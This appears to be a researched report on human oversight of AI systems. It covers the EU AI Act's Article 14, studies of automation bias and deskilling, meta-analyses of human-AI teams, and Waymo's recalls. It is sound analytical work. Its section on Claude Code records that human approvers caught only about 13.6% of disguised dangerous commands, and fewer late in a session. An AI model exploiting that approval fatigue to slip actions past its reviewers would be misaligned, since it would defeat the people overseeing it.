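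According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the result. By the same reasoning, an owner cannot fairly blame a reviewer who had no real choice. People in that position seem to feel less involved. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less influence on a drone crash than participants with a meaningful choice.

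The four conditions come from a conceptual argument, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers cannot rule out bad intentions among reviewers, but can make good ones more likely by giving reviewers satisfying work that lets them see their own contribution.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act lists what high-risk systems must let their human overseers do. The table matches the list on the European Commission's *Article 14* page with the four conditions, mostly following the comparison by Sterz and colleagues.

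| Condition | What Article 14 requires a system to allow |
|---|---|
| Causal power | Overriding or reversing an output, and stopping the system safely |
| Epistemic access | Understanding the system's abilities and limits, monitoring it, and interpreting its output correctly |
| Self-control | Deciding not to use the system in a particular situation, and staying aware of automation bias |
| Fitting intentions | No direct equivalent |

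Sterz and colleagues point out that the list covers the system's output but not its input. A reviewer who understood the agent's $3,400 offer but didn't examine the builder's quote would have missed the error in the roof claim.

The requirements apply only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, so some systems may not need all of them. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

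None of these duties applies yet. The postponed date of 2 December 2027 applies only to the Act's eight high-risk areas. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the date at 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by EU product legislation, such as safety components. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The insurer's agent is outside the eight areas, so the insurer would have to decide for itself whether to have a human check.

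### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

A reviewer with enough authority and information may still lack practice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to operators, who then have harder work and fewer chances to practise.

Operators who monitor an automated plant lose skill, and they also know less about what the plant is doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for its current state, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for that. Something has probably gone wrong as well, so the job calls for more skill than usual.

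Having a person watch the system all day is not a reliable check. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Keeping a log does not ensure that operators pay attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The same thing could happen at the insurer. Suppose each employee used to decide 20 claims a day, one of them hard. If the agent takes all the easy claims, a reviewer may face 20 hard ones a day, and the old average time per claim will be far too short. A new employee might never learn what an ordinary claim looks like. Bainbridge saw a similar risk in automated plants, which relied on skills that operators had gained before automation and that later operators would lack.

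Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. The insurer's random sample could serve the same purpose if reviewers decided those claims without seeing the agent's answer. Training cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. She also concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

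Bainbridge also raised a more basic objection. If a company uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, she argued, then a person asked to judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable has an impossible task. Her objection is strong when the reviewer repeats the system's work, for example by estimating a repair price from the same photographs, but weaker when the reviewer has information that the system lacks, as in the roof claim. Once the insurer gives its agent current local prices, the reviewer may have little to add on that point and should look for other missing facts.

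### How well people judge causes

The human check also depends on people's own causal reasoning, which has known weaknesses. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, review 20 years of their experiments on people who see a cause where there is only coincidence. Participants typically look at 40 to 50 records of fictitious patients, one at a time. Each record shows whether the patient took a drug and whether the patient recovered. Participants then rate the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The usual standard for a correct answer is

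Δp = P(recovery | drug) − P(recovery | no drug)

If 80 of 100 patients recover with the drug and 80 of 100 recover without it, Δp is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and the records provide no evidence that the drug works. Participants often rate such drugs as effective anyway. The illusion is stronger when recovery is common and when most patients take the drug.

Reviewers of a reliable system see mostly good outcomes. Suppose a reviewer at an insurer changes 100 payments and 80 of the customers are satisfied. This doesn't show that the changes helped, because 80 of every 100 customers with unchanged payments may be satisfied too. The insurer can find out only by recording both results, and the comparison is fair only if the two groups of claims were similar to begin with.

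Matute and colleagues stress that the illusion of causality has nothing to do with intelligence and that scientific thinking is the best protection against it. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* supports training, but a brief explanation may not be enough. In *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients*, telling people that chance had decided who got the treatment did not reduce the illusion.

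The experiments may understate how well people judge causation. People are generally good at detecting real causal relations, and *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* argues that the usual scale exaggerates their tendency to see causes where there are none. When the right answer is 0 on a scale from 0 to 100, an unsure participant can only err by answering too high.

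Language models can make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three models 1,000 medical scenarios in which the treatment made no difference. The average effectiveness rating was 76 for GPT-4o-Mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three models are now old, and no people took the same test.

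*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) directly compared more than 20 language models with 48 students on questions about two independent causes of one effect. For example, either a burst pipe or a leaking roof can make a ceiling wet. If the ceiling is wet, a roof leak is less likely when a pipe has burst than when the pipe is intact, because the burst pipe already explains the water. The students' estimates for one cause were only about 10 points lower when the other was present than when it was absent, while most models adjusted much more. The students also tended to treat one cause as a sign of the other even when they knew nothing about the effect, an error that most models avoided.

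However, the students allowed more for causes the question did not mention, such as an overflowing bath. A reviewer needs that habit when checking what information the system lacked. The instructions did not specify whether to consider other causes, so the result does not show that the students were right to consider them, or that they would find the missing cause in a real case. Dettki and colleagues suggest that models could complement people where human biases are a problem. The insurer might have a model check the reasoning from the stated facts while a person looks for missing facts, but it would need to test that combination first.

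People and models can also miss the same things. Alderete and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which language-model agents had to work out which objects switched on a machine. Like human adults, the agents readily found the rule when any one of the objects was enough, but failed when the machine needed two together. A reviewer and a model could both miss an error that occurs only when two conditions coincide, such as a storm and a change in policy wording.

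Reviewers also need the quick and clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for expert intuition. The insurer should tell reviewers how the claims they reviewed turned out, including those on which they agreed with the agent.

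## What studies show about human oversight

Adding a person to an AI system can make its decisions less accurate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment tested people alone, AI alone, and the two together. To compare very different tasks, the paper expressed each result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

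| People and AI together, compared with | Average g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| People alone, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI alone, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The loss came mainly from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone, though that gain could be due to chance.

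In one study in the collection, an AI system was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People judged 55% of the reviews correctly on their own and 69% with the AI's help, which was less than the AI scored alone. With birds, people scored 81% on their own and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

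In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is how many human checks work. The results should therefore concern an owner who has permitted a domain because the system does well there, since that is where a reviewer is most likely to lower accuracy. However, an average score does not distinguish trivial errors from disastrous ones, and a reviewer who introduces errors in a few easy cases may still be worth having if they stop the worst mistakes.

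### Newer systems and the role of feedback

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). They used AI agents to find studies and extract the results, which produced 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

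Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, or about 9%, included the AI working alone. The rest can show that AI helped people, but not that people improved on the AI alone, which an owner needs to know before paying for human reviewers. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although that result is exploratory. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so they may have missed errors made by the AI agents.

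Some newer experiments do find a benefit from pairing people with AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly on their own, and GPT-4o did better with a person than without one. People also improved on questions that the AI could not answer alone. The paper attributes this to people's skill at drawing out useful answers and checking them for errors, a more active role than approving a finished output.

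Experimental design may also explain part of the loss. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the first meta-analysis. A typical participant had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Participants received such feedback in only ten of the papers. In those, the human and AI together scored slightly above the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), compared with slightly below it in the rest (g = −0.17). Either figure alone could be due to chance.

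The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. The average was then +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may help people only if they can learn from experience which ones to believe. But the +0.30 comes from 24 comparisons, and none of the experiments measured the effect of feedback by giving it to some people and withholding it from others, so the studies that offered feedback may have differed in other ways. The result supports giving reviewers feedback, but it is weak evidence of how much that will help.

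### A theorem about combining judgements

Even perfectly rational reviewers could not settle whom to believe when the parties disagree just by knowing how sure each one is. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, considered two or more parties who each estimate the probability that something is true. The estimates are calibrated, meaning that of all the cases a party gives a 90% probability, 90% turn out to be true. A fixed rule then turns the estimates into a yes or no.

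Suppose an insurer's agent and a reviewer each estimate whether 150 claims are valid. The figures are invented.

| Number of claims | Agent's estimate | Reviewer's estimate | Valid claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 20% | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 90% | 0 |
| 40 | 20% | 20% | 10 |

The agent and the reviewer are both calibrated. The agent gives 100 claims a 90% chance of being valid, and 90 of them are. It gives the other 50 a 20% chance, and 10 of them are valid. The same is true of the reviewer. Either one alone would decide 130 of the 150 claims correctly.

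If the insurer follows whichever of the two is more confident, it gets 120 claims right. The more confident one is wrong on all 20 claims where they disagree, perhaps because each has noticed a real problem that the other missed. Averaging the estimates gives 55% on those claims, so the insurer would pay them and make the same mistakes. Refusing every disputed claim would give 140 correct decisions, but the insurer could not know that from the estimates alone, and with different claims that rule could be the worst of the three.

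More generally, the theorem shows that any fixed rule guaranteed never to do worse than the least accurate party must, in effect, always follow the same party. The one exception is when another party's estimate is exactly 0% or 100%, which is always safe to follow because the estimates are calibrated. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one party decide and the other override only obvious errors.

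The theorem concerns guarantees, and a rule that can fail in some situation may still work well in most. It also covers only rules that depend on the estimates. An insurer that kept records of both the estimates and the true outcomes could learn that disagreement was a bad sign and use this, but the pattern might not hold after a distribution shift. A human causal check partly avoids the problem when the reviewer brings a decisive new fact, such as proof that a policy has lapsed, but not when the reviewer only feels more confident than the system.

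### Child-welfare screening

Evidence from real workplaces is rarer than laboratory evidence, because organizations seldom let researchers insert errors into decisions that matter. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided an accidental test. County staff answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate. From August 2016, a system used county records to give each case a risk score from 1 to 20. It also flagged the highest-risk cases, which staff could leave uninvestigated only with a supervisor's approval.

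The county later found that some database queries had been returning zeros, which made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions. Among cases that showed a score from 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the others. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged cases, but 57% of those flagged by mistake.

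The investigations supported the staff's choices. The county went on to provide services in more than half of the investigated cases whose displayed score of 11 to 15 should have been higher, compared with 15% of the other cases in that range. Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still see the original records, including information the faulty queries had missed, and that they had learned to make these decisions before the system existed. Staff hired after the system was introduced might rely on the score more. The researchers could not vary these conditions, so the study does not establish how much each one mattered. They also did not test whether staff would have done better than a correctly calculated score.

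### Bail decisions

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in a large US city. Judges there decide whether to release defendants before trial, and an algorithm recommends release or detention based on the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Judges often override its recommendations.

A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even if they are good at judging risk, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They also had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so the behavior of people released by lenient judges gave the researchers some evidence of how people detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

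Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the rate of misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm had about as much experience as their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The difference seems to come from how judges used facts that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the others put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for serious violence, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, which did not detectably improve results.

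The two field studies are compatible, because staff in Allegheny County could look up facts that a broken system had missed, while most of the judges were overriding a working one. In both places, the helpful overrides seem to have used relevant information that the system lacked. Ideally, an owner would let only the best reviewers override the system, but identifying them takes many cases. If a reviewer makes 20 overrides in a year and 12 are right, that may be luck, since someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about a quarter of the time.

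A recommendation can itself also affect decisions. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that a recommendation changes how much a judge stands to lose by making a particular decision. An owner who wants independent judgement could therefore show reviewers the evidence or the risk estimate without a recommendation.

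### Automation bias with language models

Language models present wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and recent trials show that trained doctors often accept the wrong ones. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. The researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions for a randomly chosen half of the doctors.

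In a trial where both groups of doctors had access to ChatGPT, those given flawed suggestions in three cases scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If it came entirely from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the flawed advice was probably larger. Because both groups had AI, the trial does not show whether doctors would have done better without it.

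*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports another trial, which tested a remedy. In it, 72 doctors trained in using AI saw suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each suggestion, based on ratings by three other language models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, although the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic light would be less useful for errors that the other models share.

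Asking people to check the AI's sources may not be enough either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer questions about skin disease before and after seeing an AI system's answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The system led them to correct 110 wrong answers, but also to abandon 23 right ones.

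The doctors also judged whether the citations supported the system's answer. In some cases, a doctor started with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one. The doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 such cases when the citations seemed not to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 when they seemed to. The numbers are small, and the questions with misleading citations may have been harder. Still, these doctors had looked at the evidence as instructed, and the evidence led many of them to change a right answer to a wrong one.

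Long experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

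### Loss of skill

A reviewer who relies on AI may also become worse at the work, as Bainbridge warned in 1983. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for bowel growths that could become cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, 28.4% of the time in the three months before the system was introduced and 22.4% of the time in the three months after.

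All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the fall. Differences between the patients might explain it, since the later group included fewer women and more people under sedation. The researchers adjusted for some differences but did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how many adenomas they find. The average number of adenomas found per procedure also fell, but by an amount that could be due to chance.

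A later trial in Norway did not find a loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
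|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more growths with AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their results without it were no better or worse than before. For experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a growth. The Polish study estimated a fall of 31%, but its results are compatible with a fall of anywhere from 11% to 47%, so chance could explain the difference between the studies. The studies also used different AI systems and counted different growths, and in Norway some of the inexperienced doctors did few procedures in the last phase. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another colonoscopy study as reassuring. An owner should treat loss of skill as possible but not inevitable, and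 occasionally test reviewers on cases without AI.

### Approving an agent's requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are probably safe, so that rate alone does not prove that people are careless. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue," in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users turn on automatic approval for all requests in about 20% of sessions, and do so more often as they gain experience.

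A better measure is how often people stop requests they should refuse. In a test by Anthropic, people caught a disguised dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 attempts (13.6%), according to a blog post by the company Hyrax. They caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier caught 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline.

If the insurer's reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors instead of 60%, its error-rate threshold for review would rise from 1.67% to about 7.4%. At a catch rate of 5%, the threshold would be 20%. Disguised commands are harder to spot than many ordinary mistakes, so a real reviewer might do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it has made automatic checking the default in its product.

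People seem to take larger decisions more seriously. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. They may reject a plan because they want something different, so the figure does not measure how many dangers they catch. Still, it suggests that an owner should ask people to approve a few plans and let software check the individual steps.

### Ben Green's critique and replies to it

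If reviewers miss most errors, requiring human review may do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. Ben Green makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and found that they assume people can provide it, although the evidence suggests they cannot. The policies therefore create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm because a person will check it, and both the agency and the supplier can avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

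Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. He would then give the public a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency adopts the system. He does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone.

Several of the findings above are evidence that people can oversee algorithms. Staff in Allegheny County corrected many wrong scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite this as a reason not to automate such decisions fully. Berger and colleagues would add that most experiments gave people no chance to learn, so those experiments may understate what trained reviewers can do. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that the law or ethics sometimes rules out full automation. In those settings the alternative is a person working alone, and people usually perform better with AI than without it.

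These replies limit Green's argument more than they refute it. They show that oversight can work under favourable conditions, and he asks agencies to prove that their own conditions are favourable. His criticism applies most strongly to rules that only require a person to be involved. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires more, but sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An agency could meet a requirement for human oversight with reviewers who catch few errors.

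### Errors caused by a change in conditions

The case for a human check in a restricted domain depends on people noticing when conditions change, but most of this evidence concerns the errors a system makes even under the conditions it was built for. Reviewers can learn from experience how often these errors occur and what they look like. After a distribution shift, many errors may have the same new cause, and reviewers still trust the system because it worked well before.

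Leaving out unusual cases can reverse the result of an experiment on human review. Suppose that review lowers accuracy by one percentage point on ordinary insurance claims, because reviewers overturn some correct decisions, but raises it by 20 points on claims affected by a storm. Review then improves overall accuracy if more than about 5% of claims come from the storm. A study of only ordinary claims would correctly find that review lowers accuracy on them, but would miss the benefit on storm claims. That benefit depends on the storm misleading reviewers less than it misleads the system.

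Very few of the studies described here directly address which of these happens. Vaccaro and colleagues break down their 2024 results by task, type of AI and several other factors, but not by whether conditions had changed. *Confirmation bias* cites one experiment that did test this. Han Liu and colleagues (2021) used examples unlike the AI's training data in three tasks, and people working with the AI did no better than the AI alone. This is evidence against assuming that people will make up for what a system lacks, but three tasks cannot show how trained staff would perform in their own field.

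Two other studies come close to testing whether people notice when a change in conditions makes a system fail. Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists ten correct suggestions to build trust, then introduced errors into 12 of the next 40, much as a system might start to fail after working well. Even the most experienced radiologists often went along with the errors. But the errors did not come from a change in the patients, so there was no new pattern for the radiologists to notice. In Allegheny County, the inputs had changed and staff often compensated, but they could see the correct records. The old records would not help them after a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, such as a rise in repair prices.

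An insurer could test this more directly with past claims. Reviewers would first work through several hundred ordinary claims with the agent, then receive claims from after a storm without being told of the change. Other staff would decide the same claims without the agent, and the agent would decide them alone. The insurer could compare accuracy before and after the change, and count how many wrong payments reviewers approved before anyone reported a problem.

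## How limits on driverless cars have held

Recall reports for driverless taxis are a detailed public record of how well limits on the cars' driving conditions work in practice. A company that finds a safety defect in vehicles on US roads must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), with dates and a remedy. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, filed at least five recalls for its driverless taxis between December 2025 and November 2026. Because Waymo owns all the cars, it usually responds to a recall by updating their software or narrowing the conditions in which they may drive, without taking them to a garage.

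The safeguard can fail if the boundary includes conditions the cars cannot handle, or if a car misses a hazard or detects it but responds badly. The remote staff who help the cars can also fail.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather.

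Waymo's software detected water that might be deep, but on faster roads it could slow the car without stopping it, when the car should have stopped.

Waymo tightened its limits the same day, using weather rules and map changes to bar its cars from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The company called the new limits an interim remedy, and NHTSA told it to file an amended report describing the permanent one.

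Narrowing the domain took less than a day, which is much faster than writing and testing new driving software. But weather and location only partly predict where water collects. About a month later, Waymo paused service in Atlanta and San Antonio over concerns about flooded roads, according to *Waymo suspends freeway driving amid safety concerns* (Hawkins, 2026). The company apparently did not trust the April limits to keep its cars out of the water in those cities, though the pause does not prove that another car had driven into a flood. Passengers there also lost trips on dry streets.

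### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public in November 2025. Over the following year, its cars entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the first 13 incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) summarises the later filing, 26E086, which covers the other 11.

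| Date in 2026 | Entries | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six, in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars handled closures |
| 18 May | Seven, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo halted freeway trips, updated the software from 16 June and began to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight | Waymo made a change on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
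| 9 November | Three | California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles |

Press accounts differ on the order of events in November. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, says that three cars entered a closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November, which would be the day before Waymo made its change. The recall filing dates an entry by three cars to 9 November, and Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes its description of lanes that cones marked as closed for construction. These are probably the same three cars, and the filing is the better authority because it is Waymo's formal report to the regulator. If its date is right, the cars entered closed lanes three days after a change meant to keep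 them away from such lanes.

The causes differed between cities. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise that ramps were closed and drove past the signs into planned construction zones. The boundary on where they could drive had already failed, since ramps due to close can be taken off the map before any car sets out.

In the Bay Area, the seven cars drove between cones that closed off a lane. According to Waymo's filing, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Setting the wrong priorities is a failure of response, and it can be hard to spot because each rule may be sensible by itself. For example, moving away from a merging truck is usually right, but not if the next lane is empty because people are working there.

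Waymo's June remedy addressed every part of the safeguard. New software recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote staff do more if a car entered a zone. Its cars entered construction zones eleven more times in the autumn. Wilkins quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which suggests that detection and response had both failed again.

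The fix may have seemed to work for a while, because the entries that Rivers describes began in October, at least two months after trips resumed. Waymo's filing dates the restart to 25 June, but Holt (2026) reported it on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, so the company probably brought trips back in stages.

### Why testing could miss the problem

Few trips involved entering a closed lane. Waymo says it provides over half a million trips a week, which comes to about 2.9 million between 1 October and 9 November. Eleven entries in that time is about one for every 260,000 trips. Most trips probably did not use a freeway. If a tenth did, the rate was about one entry for every 26,000 freeway trips. By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed about 78,000 freeway trips without an entry to show that the true rate was lower.

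The entries also came in clusters. Five of the six in Phoenix happened on one day, all seven in the Bay Area in May happened on another, and three more happened on 9 November. Those three days account for 15 of the 24 entries. Clusters are to be expected when cars share the same software, and they make the first entry a valuable warning. If the company can close that stretch of road to the rest of the fleet within minutes, it can prevent the others.

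Some information about closures can come only from people on the scene. California's new rules let local emergency officials declare temporary zones that driverless cars may not enter and that cars already inside must leave, according to Sierra Daily News. Officials can also ask a company to direct its fleet out of an area, or away from it, within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This lets someone who knows about a fire or a police operation directly change where the cars may drive, though it would be less useful for a hazard that moves.

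One of the incidents behind California's freeway ban involved such a hazard. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Rivers writes that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

### Who decides when the boundary can widen again

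California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that its cars had again entered construction zones despite earlier restrictions and fixes. Waymo must now provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV therefore treats construction zones as part of the domain the cars must handle. A rule excluding construction zones would not help much if the car could not recognise one.

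In the spring, Waymo decided for itself when to stop and when to restart. The November order gave the decision to restart to the DMV, at least in California. Waymo also stopped freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo continues to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. This lets it collect evidence while someone is there to take over.

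A regulator's approval does not always cover the ability that later fails. The DMV approved a larger operational design domain for Waymo in November 2025. In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), Waymo then asked a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, to approve an updated passenger safety plan for that domain. The Commission (2026) approved the plan on 14 August, between the June recall and the November ban. An assessor should not read this approval of a passenger safety plan as a finding that the cars could recognise a closed lane.

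### School buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but then drove on too early. Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

1. Waymo's software already included a feature that kept cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses.
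2. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do.
3. While waiting for a school bus, a car could now calculate that it was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
4. The car then drove on to clear the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its arm out.

The car had detected the bus, but its response failed because avoiding an obstruction took priority over staying still. The boundary was not at fault, and the roads had not changed. The company had changed one part of the software, and another part that had worked before began to cause harm. This is why the invented insurance boundary described earlier expires whenever the model changes.

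Waymo found the fault fairly quickly through monitoring. The first known case was on 22 September, soon after the release reached most of the fleet. In October, engineers investigated an increase in cars passing school buses and found the cause. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, six to eight weeks after the first case. By then the cars had received 12 citations related to the fault but had caused no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

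In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). The query covers nearly 3,000 cars, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

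The period after the fix was much longer than the period before it, so most of the cases could come after the fix even if it lowered the rate. Suppose cars passed ten stopped buses a month for the two months before the fix and four a month for ten school months afterwards. Two-thirds of the cases, 40 out of 60, would come after the fix, even though the rate had fallen by 60%. NHTSA would need the number of cases per encounter with a stopped bus to judge whether the fix helped. The later cases do show that the fix did not solve the whole problem, perhaps because some have a different cause.

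### An officer's hand signals

The second recall of November 2026 concerned how Waymo's cars respond to police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. A human driver would normally understand that an order to stop still applies when a truck passes in front of the officer, because the reason for the order remains. Waymo completed a software update for the fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

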